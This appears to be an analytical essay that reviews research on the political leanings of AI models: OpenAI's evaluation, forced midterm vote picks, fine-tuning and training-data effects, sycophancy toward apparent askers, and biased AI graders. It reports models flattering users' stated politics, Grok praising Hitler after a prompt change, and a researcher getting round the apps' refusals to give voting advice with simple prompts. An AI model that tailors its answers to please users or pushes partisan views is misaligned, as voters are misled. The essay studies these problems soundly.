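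These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it. A model that is even-handed on only 94 percent of pairs would still have about a 63 percent chance of passing at least 34 of them. The test was better at detecting a single lopsided pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbour in seven of ten trials of the Republican version and one of ten trials of the Democratic version. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, but it concerns one request, not the model's politics in general.

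### OpenAI's five faults

In October 2025, OpenAI tested how well its models stay objective when users' prompts are politically slanted. One set of five prompts is about the US border with Mexico. In the neutral version, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The user in the charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't involved, while the user in the charged liberal version calls border policy racist.

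On the company's bias scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower. The company found little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts. It found moderate bias on charged prompts, mostly opinions that the model stated as its own, one-sided coverage, and language that amplified the user's anger. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. This is a kind of political lean, because the models were more willing to go along with an angry liberal than with an angry conservative.

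OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in a hundred were about politics, a rate of 0.01 percent overall would mean that 1 percent of the political ones were biased. OpenAI says the figure is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions.

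OpenAI left answers that draw on web searches out of the evaluation. People who ask about an election usually need current information, so the evaluation omits an important part of what ChatGPT does. To help meet that need, ChatGPT now uses information on registration, deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms.

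A test by Forum AI, which covered accuracy and sources as well as bias, found far worse results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure isn't a measure of slant, because a balanced answer could still fail for a weak source. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained at least one factual error, which may harm voters more than a slight lean.

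### Among other countries' parties

All these tests use American questions, and "left" means something different elsewhere. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer health care counted as left-leaning in the Post's test, but Denmark has tax-funded health care for everyone, and supporting it doesn't place a Danish party on the left. Nor does opposing the death penalty place a party on the left in the European Union, where no country has it.

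In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real motions instead of answering questions written for the study. They used 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the preambles, which argue for a motion, and kept only the part that calls for action. The models had to reply "for" or "against", but could also abstain in the Spanish test.

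The researchers placed the models among the parties using political scientists' ratings of each party on two scales, one from left to right on economics and the other from socially liberal to traditional and nationalist. They fitted a formula that estimates a party's two ratings from its voting record, then applied it to the models' votes. When they estimated each party's ratings with a formula fitted to the other parties, the estimates accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the variation. That is a good result, although each country had only 9 to 15 parties for fitting the formula.

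The parties closest to the models differed by country. In the Netherlands, the models were level with centre-left parties on economics but much less socially liberal. They scored around 5 or 6 on social questions, near the Christian democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. In Norway, they were close to the Labour Party and the parties to its left. In Spain, they fell between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, and were slightly further right on economics than in the other two countries. In all three countries, they were some distance from the conservative right.

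The paper describes the models as centre-left on economics and liberal-progressive on social matters in all three countries, but the Dutch social scores don't fit that description well. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so the results may not apply to the models people use in late 2026. The study is more useful for showing that the same set of models can look moderate compared with one parliament and clearly left-wing compared with another.

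Danish researchers tested more recent models in February and March 2026, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release. They gave the models questionnaires that Danish voters use to compare candidates. All the models came out at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

The researchers then built fictitious voters out of real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance, which favours free markets and low taxes. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. A single left-right score would hide much of this, because the models favoured one right-wing party over others. Being left out of the recommendations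 would matter more to a Conservative candidate than the model's average position.

### Forced to choose in the 2026 midterms

The most striking test of models from autumn 2026 asked them outright whom to vote for. On 21 October Convovo, a design and research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 the names of 479 midterm races. It told them to search the web, name one candidate and not hedge. It asked about every race three times, which produced 1,437 answers from each model. Figures that 林承志 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, took from Convovo's public data give this breakdown:

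| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

When choosing midterm candidates, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent. News reports gave higher figures, 97 percent for GPT and 92 percent for Grok, because they counted only answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties. A district's partisan lean seems to have mattered little. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

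GPT's preference could be slight even at 97 percent. A voter who only slightly prefers the Democratic platform may still vote for the Democrat in every race on the ballot, because each race presents much the same choice. Convovo forbade hedging, so it measured which side each model prefers but not how strongly.

OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and required a recommendation, while ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo confirmed that the consumer apps for both models refused the question. But Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched his earlier results.

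Few people seem to ask a model directly how they should vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude. Politics in the broad sense accounted for 5.75 percent. By Election Day that share had risen to about 10 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about those contests, so a slanted answer could have more influence there than in a Senate race.

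At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 of the races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a rerun of all 479 races under the same conditions, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Grok's Republican lean had disappeared, but the reruns changed two things at once, so web search alone may not have caused it.

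## Does a model's political lean come from its designers?

GPT and Grok recommended opposite parties in the same midterm races, and many people would attribute this to the politics of the companies that made them. This causal claim is narrower than the claim that every design carries values.

A model's political lean could come from its training text, the people who rate its answers, the written principles and reward models that developers use in fine-tuning, or instructions that a company adds on purpose. Developers choose all of these, so in one sense they are always responsible for the lean, but they may have wanted it, overlooked it or inherited it. Researchers have some evidence about which of these happened because a few developers release their models at several stages of training.

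### Before and after fine-tuning

The obvious experiment is to put the same questions to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to its fine-tuned version. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this with three families of models, using policy questions from large surveys of American voters. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Fine-tuning moved every model to the left:

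| Model | Shift on 2022 questions | Shift on 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

On the 2022 questions, the Qwen and Falcon base models were close to voters who favour neither party, while Llama's was already between weak and strong Democrats. All three ended up near the strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that three families of older models moved in the same direction, using 89 political statements, each presented in 30 ways.

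These results may overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because base models are bad at answering questions, and bad answers can look like moderate views. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) used twelve scales of political attitudes to compare one small Llama model before and after fine-tuning. The base model got the most liberal score possible on one scale but strongly agreed with every statement on a scale of sexism, so it may have been agreeing with whatever it read. The fine-tuned version was 11 percent more liberal on average, but only about 3 percent more liberal without the sexism scale.

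Aldahoul and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options to catch models that always pick the first one, and dropped a fourth model family that did so. Their check would not catch a model that supports every proposal, left or right, which would score near the centre. Faulborn and colleagues found that one Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when a request was phrased one way and strongly right-wing when it was phrased another.

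Other comparisons show smaller shifts after fine-tuning. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on some, including one about stay-at-home parenting. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) scored models in role-played political conflicts from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Qwen's base model scored 25.7 and its fine-tuned version 26.1.

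Fine-tuning probably moves many models to the left, but it also makes their answers more consistent, so some of the apparent shift may be a slight lean that was already there and became easier to detect.

### What the text contributes

If a faint lean exists before fine-tuning, it probably comes from the training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the data behind three openly documented models and used AI classifiers to label them left, right or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents were political, but every collection had between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

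The researchers then compared the data with the models on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. The models tended to lean most strongly on the same issues as the documents, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only one of the three with data available from every stage, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model. This is good evidence that the pattern of a model's opinions follows its training data. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the lean, because the correlation would be just as high if the model exaggerated or halved every stance in the data. Eight issues is also a very small sample, and nobody altered the data to see whether the model changed.

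The text used for fine-tuning was even more lopsided. In OLMo 3's example conversations, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1. So a model whose lean appears during fine-tuning could still have inherited it from the fine-tuning data.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) varied the training data by fine-tuning the same Llama and Qwen base models on two popular collections of examples. They tested the models repeatedly during training with 550 questions about contested subjects. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and 72 percent of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of AI-written examples, and 67 percent of the relevant ones supported the topic under discussion. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it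 in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, its share of neutral answers barely increased, but its share of answers in favour of immigration rose by 15 points.

Both collections were compiled to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them politics. A developer who trains a model on WildChat also copies some habits of OpenAI's older model, including its caution. A political lean can therefore pass from one company's model to another's without either company intending it.

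### Raters, reward models and written principles

Many writers on left-wing AI suspect that the lean comes from the people who rate answers. In theory these raters could have a large effect, since training can turn a 60 percent preference into near unanimity. But they can pass on a political preference only if the answers they compare differ politically. Bhatia and colleagues examined two standard collections of rated answers and found that the preferred and rejected ones differed mostly in tone, length and style. Training on them usually changed the models' stances little, though under one algorithm support on climate change rose by 27 points.

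When the researchers wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that did take opposite sides, the effect on the model depended on the training algorithm. One common method raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points when the pairs favoured immigration. Another, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly changed that support in either direction until the researchers reduced the penalty. The engineer who sets that penalty may have more influence over the model's politics than the raters do.

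The choice of raters still matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to questions involving gender. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The study didn't test whether the models leaned left or right, so it shows only that raters' politics can affect a model's manner.

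A reward model is also an imperfect record of what raters want, because developers build it from a base model with its own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained reward models from different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The resulting models still favoured different values. Replacing liberal raters with a balanced panel would not remove such differences.

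Written principles are harder to study, since companies rarely release a version of a model trained without them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked for an opinion. Every system tended to agree with the user about pineapple on pizza, so all were capable of flattery. On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every persuasion, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. The pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined closely resemble one another, so differences this large probably come from the companies' later choices. However, Timoneda warns that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour.

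### Grok and Arya

A model doesn't simply take on its designers' politics, and a company that sets out to build a conservative one may not succeed. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that rival chatbots were too "woke". When users objected that the first version of Grok sounded liberal too, Musk blamed the internet text it had learned from and promised to improve it. Two years later, Americans of both parties still rated xAI's models among the most left-leaning.

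xAI's instructions to Grok changed several times during 2025, and the changes quickly affected its replies. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it responded by publishing Grok's prompts.

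In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, which Khetan and Khetan mention as one reason people distrust chatbots. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction. It later blamed the behaviour on a separate update, live for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. A later system prompt allowed Grok to set aside loaded political questions and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

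These episodes show that a company, or one employee, can change a model's political behaviour within hours without retraining it. They also show that a sentence of instructions controls the result poorly. xAI intended to make Grok less politically correct, but nobody there is known to have asked for praise of Hitler, so that praise looks more like the result of negligence than of intent.

Later versions of Grok have moved to the right in some respects. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven models scored between 25 and 39. Grok's answers varied so much, however, that its score was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to suit liberal users but still did so for conservatives. Its average position stayed about the same, so an ordinary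 bias score would not have shown the change.

xAI's model has also written an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of Ohio's 2019 abortion law with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor, Mike DeWine, signed it, while Grokipedia introduces DeWine as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier rated the chance that the author supports conservatives as almost nil for the first sentence and almost certain for the second. That is far too confident, since the description could be accurate and a liberal could have written it, but the choice of which true facts to include can certainly give an article a slant.

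Gab's political purpose for Arya was plainer than xAI's for Grok. In 2024, users got Arya to reveal instructions to be impartial and also to believe that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 election had been rigged. Yet in The Washington Post's 2026 test, half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The Post used its own system prompt, so if Gab still relies mainly on instructions to make Arya conservative, the test may have removed much of their effect.

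Arya's answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's lean reflects its makers' politics. A conservative model is still possible, since researchers have made right-leaning models quite cheaply by fine-tuning them on political text. But a company will probably get the usual lean unless it trains for a different one.

### Could the lean reflect evidence?

A defender of current models might say that some of the lean needs no correction because the evidence on some disputed questions favours the left. Neuman and colleagues similarly conclude that the liberal tilt is not an error to correct. They distinguish bias, meaning distorted or closed-minded judgment, from "epistemic differences", meaning judgments that emphasise different principles. But one of their main findings is a preference for fairness over loyalty, which is a difference in values that more evidence wouldn't settle.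 They also rely partly on the models' own explanations of their lean, although they acknowledge that a model has no record of how each stage of training affected it.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) seemed to support the evidence explanation more directly. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts from which they had removed the little political material they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model.

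The pattern across topics makes it doubtful that reward models trained to recognise truth leaned left because left-wing statements are more often true. The models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions and the right on the death penalty, and neither subject is mainly a matter of fact. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have phrased one side's more convincingly. The researchers also tested whether false statements and right-wing ones shared simple habits of wording, such as the use of "not". Shared wording seemed to explain the result for one collection but not for the other three, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause.

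Evidence that a model's size affects its lean is also inconclusive. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties and found the strongest left-wing lean in larger models, but Faulborn and colleagues found little effect of size. Perhaps larger models know more and this knowledge pushes them left, but the questionnaire doesn't test this, because it asks for positions on policy rather than facts.

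To separate evidence from values, a tester needs questions with known answers, some of which please the left and some the right. A model that follows the evidence should do equally well on both. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from findings in leading economics and finance journals. For example, people who favour markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while people who favour government intervention would expect employment not to fall. The paper identified 878 findings on which the two groups would predict different results and one group would be right. The interventionist prediction was correct in 507 cases and the market prediction in 371.

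Fifty-eight percent of the published findings favoured intervention, so a model that leaned the same way would often be right. Twenty models averaged 70.3 percent accuracy on findings that favoured intervention and 59.8 percent on those that favoured markets. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on the interventionist findings. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the average gap only from 10.5 percentage points to 9.5.

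Even this gap need not be ideological, because sensible guessing could also produce it. A model might know 30 percent of the answers and guess the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7 percent of the time because that is how often it is correct. It would then score about 70 percent on questions where the interventionist answer is correct and 60 percent on the others, almost exactly the measured averages. The calculation is rough, since the models could also answer that an effect was absent or mixed.

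The models' mistakes are better evidence of a political lean. The imaginary model would err equally often in each direction. Among commercial models, interventionist errors exceeded market errors by only 2.3 percent of all errors, so most of their accuracy gap could reflect the balance of published evidence. Among models with downloadable weights, the excess was 7.3 percent. It was close to zero in two Qwen base models (−2.0 and 1.9 percent) but was 9.6 and 16.9 percent in their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning made these models more accurate overall, but it also gave their mistakes a political direction that the evidence cannot justify.

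Some newer models no longer show this gap. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 83 percent on both groups, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the market findings. A developer can therefore remove this kind of lean without making the model less accurate. However, the journals may also lean if economists study or publish some results more readily than others, and a model that matches the literature perfectly can still inherit that lean.

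The evidence explanation can also apply only to factual questions, and better tests wouldn't change that. It might explain a model's answer on how a minimum wage affects hiring, but not its support for abolishing the electoral college, because that position depends on what people want from an election.

### Different causes, different remedies

Designers cause much of a model's political lean through their choice of text, examples and algorithms. But there is little evidence that most developers' own politics explain the lean, and Grok and Arya show that a model can lean the opposite way from its developers. Grok also shows that a company can deliberately shift its model's lean, so one company's good intentions don't guarantee another's.

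If a company gives its model a political lean on purpose, the public needs to know what the company told the model and when that changed. Published system prompts help, but outsiders have to trust that the published version is the one in use. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for auditing models for ideological steering. The researchers tested it on Grok 4's published system prompt and on a copy they had rewritten with a conservative Christian slant. The results suggest that the method can work on long, realistic prompts. Regular tests like this could alert the public to unannounced changes.

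To avoid negligence, developers need to test a model's politics after every round of training, even when the training has nothing to do with politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge of sport would have missed these changes.

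A lean inherited from training data is the hardest to remedy, because it can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the political make-up of their training data, but they don't argue for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, which could mean adding defenses of Nazism. A developer can leave the pretraining text alone and choose more balanced examples for fine-tuning, which is cheaper and, on Bhatia and colleagues' evidence, quite effective. The developer would still need to distinguish a lean in values from an accurate report of the evidence. Otherwise, balancing the examples might train the model to give wrong answers to factual questions, such as those about the minimum wage.

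## Can a test of political bias be neutral?

Developers have to measure a model's political lean before they can correct it, and the result depends on how the tester words the questions, who appears to be asking them and who grades the answers. The same model can look strongly left-wing on one test and nearly balanced on another. Sometimes one test is flawed, but the tests can both be right if they measure different behaviour.

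### The centre of a quiz

Many studies of political bias have given models the Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quiz converts the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). Calling a model left-wing because it scores −3 on economics assumes that a score of 0 is neutral.

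Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who use such quizzes don't argue for that assumption. The zero is just the point at which the quiz's weights cancel out. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed those weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the quiz's website. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. A different choice of statements would put the zero somewhere else. The statements seem to have hardly changed in 25 years, although opinion on some of them has. An average voter's score would also differ from country to country.

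Models that can't do the quiz also score near the centre, because random answers average out to about zero on both scales. The smallest of the eight models that Debevc and colleagues tested, a version of Google's Gemma 3, scored near the centre. Half of its economic answers pointed left, as would be expected by chance, compared with 71 percent for the largest Gemma 3 model.

A habit of agreeing or disagreeing can also look like ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classifies agreement with 36 of the statements as right-wing and with 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score further to the right. Debevc and colleagues calculate that choosing "strongly disagree" every time moves the social score by 4.36 points. They call the result authoritarian, while Törnberg and Schimmel's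 classification implies that it should be libertarian. In either case, a model that always strongly disagreed would get a fairly strong political score even if it had no political views.

The names of a political quiz's scales can be misleading. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three quizzes to 26 models. The Political Compass's social score had almost no correlation (0.05) with another quiz's measure of support for state authority, but a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.64) with that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism. A model that the Compass labels libertarian may therefore just be progressive about family and religion.

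Paul Röttger and colleagues began much of this criticism in 2024 with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which showed that models' answers change with the wording of the request and with whether they have to pick an option. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines the effect of forcing a choice. A model that must agree or disagree with a statement about regulating corporations can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. In that study, a fine-tuned model gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts, and the paper suggests that forced choice may cause the left-wing lean in quiz results. Forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because Americans of both parties also saw a left-wing slant in answers that models wrote freely.

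### Who appears to be asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to a user's views or expectations. Fine-tuning probably encourages it, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Survey researchers have long known that people also change their answers depending on who interviews them.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy affects measurements of bias. In April 2026 they gave six models a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, and the Political Compass. Pew records how Democrats and Republicans answer, so the researchers could measure which party each model's answers were closer to. If 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes is closer to the Democrats (a distance of 0.2) than to the Republicans (0.7).

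The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, changing only a sentence about the person asking. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another substituted "progressive Democrat". The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses. The table shows how often the six models' answers to the 500 survey questions were closer to Democrats' answers.

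| Who the asker claimed to be | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No one in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker stated no identity, all six models leaned left on both quizzes and on the survey questions. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2.

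The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by distance from the two parties' answers. This is partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. The leftward shift was 10 to 17 percentage points, which is smaller than the rightward shift but not negligible.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models were probably partly following an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might be read as a request for a conservative view. But they found a weaker version of the same lopsided pattern when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. A researcher studying policy attitudes isn't asking for a conservative view, so this version is better evidence of sycophancy.

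Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that some of the models' usual lean is sycophancy towards the people who test them. When they asked the models which answer the unnamed questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. When asked to describe this person, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

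This part of the argument is weaker. A model might name the answer it would give anyway, and the models placed the asker's politics at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly in the middle. If the lean came mainly from pleasing academics, it should shrink a lot when someone else asks. On the 30 most partisan questions, an asker who claimed to be "an ordinary American" moved the answers away from the Democrats' by only 0.035, while one who claimed to be a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's lean is easy to shift, but it doesn't show that the lean would disappear if the tester seemed neutral, and the researchers don't claim that it would.

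A single bias score describes how a model answers one kind of user. A model that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear could score as centrist on average without giving anybody a balanced answer. Testers also need to check for more than one kind of sycophancy. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models 450 policy dilemmas and varied whether the user stated an opinion, revealed a political identity or did both. Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to identities, and a model's susceptibility to one didn't predict its susceptibility to the other.

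### Wording and language

Debevc and colleagues also measured how much a tester's other choices affect a model's Political Compass results. They varied the language, the instructions, the introductory text, and the order and labels of the options. Some versions gave the model a political role to play. Using every combination would have required 134,400 versions, so for each model and role they drew 300, in 14 languages, that covered the possibilities fairly evenly.

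Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One of the larger Gemma models averaged −2.7 on economics, so a shift of 0.8 points would change its apparent lean by more than a quarter. One introductory text told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this text moved their social scores towards the authoritarian end by 0.6 to 3.1 points. It also made them more willing to agree with some statements they would normally reject, including one about racial superiority and one about astrology. Still, the larger models mostly remained on the libertarian left when the researchers averaged across versions, so these choices are more likely to distort the size of a lean than to create one.

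Language also affects what models write freely. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. An algorithm then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's own arguments for and against, and the researchers called their average position the neutral point. On every topic, the neutral point varied more between languages than between models. On public transport, for example, all 11 models' neutral points were closer to the case for it in Chinese than in Portuguese.

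Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, but systematic variation was only 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to differently worded prompts. A tester who reads a single answer therefore learns very little about a model's stance. The researchers also used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translator's word choices.

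Even-handedness in the study depended more on the topic. An AI grader judged 60 to 75 percent of the paired passages even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and more than 82 percent on each of the other topics. When a model was uneven, it usually gave more help to the side in favour, but that side isn't consistently left or right. On crime, for instance, the side in favour supported "security measures". In all 16 languages, models added more caveats when they argued against something than when they argued for it. The gap was especially large in English and German, so an English-only test would have exaggerated the problem for most of the other languages.

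### The grader's own lean

An AI grader can be too lenient or too strict with everyone, or it can favour one side. These faults affect results differently.

A grader's leniency mostly distorts the overall score. Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same 2,419 pairs to several graders. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 percent of them even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2 percent. The researchers checked 12 of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of them, GPT had passed an answer that listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. The gap was much wider in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), in which four models graded encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25 percent.

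A claim that one model is more balanced than another is easier to trust than a claim that a model is 97 percent even-handed, provided that the same grader judged both models. All four graders rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia. Amayuelas and colleagues' graders also agreed on which topics were worst.

A grader that leans to one side can change which model looks neutral. Khetan and Khetan tested their three AI graders on a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a balanced one. On their scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the balanced answer scored 15.5 on average. If 15.5 is the true centre, Claude, at 24.8, is only about 9 points to the left. Grok's score of −7.8, which seemed close to neutral, is about 23 points to the right, as far from the centre as Llama is to the left. Khetan and Khetan chose graders with different political leans,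 but all three made much the same error, so a politically mixed panel of AI graders doesn't guarantee a neutral average.

This correction is rough because it relies on one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned slightly left. But Sakhawat and colleagues found a similar tendency in a larger test, where 26 models labelled about 1,000 news articles and often called neutral ones left-leaning. The neutral ratings came from a news site that combines the ratings of media monitors, and people could dispute those too. If AI graders generally mistake balance for a left-wing lean, studies that rely on them will exaggerate how left-wing models are.

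Graders may also favour their own work. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists this among several known faults, along with a preference for longer answers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model from the Canadian company Cohere rated its own passages 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other graders did. Gemini and GPT showed almost no favouritism, so a developer that grades with its own model isn't necessarily inflating its score, but it needs to check for this bias.

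### Helping both sides and volunteering one

Tests of political bias can give conflicting results even when the tests aren't flawed. Suppose two residents ask the council's chatbot for speeches, one for moving police money to social services and one against. It writes two equally good speeches, so it would pass a test with paired prompts. Then a third resident asks whether the city should move the money, and the chatbot gives three arguments for doing so and none against, so it would fail a test like The Washington Post's.

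Both results are correct, because the speeches test what the chatbot does on request and the open question tests what it includes without being asked. A model could also have the opposite fault, giving both sides in reply to open questions but refusing to write one side's speech. A quiz instead measures which option a model picks when it can't give both sides.

Gemini 3 Flash may be a real example of the first pattern. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, it graded 99.6 percent of its own paired passages as even-handed, and the other two graders were no harsher on it. Yet in the PARETO study, its default responses pleased liberals more than conservatives. The two studies used different topics and languages, so this comparison is only suggestive.

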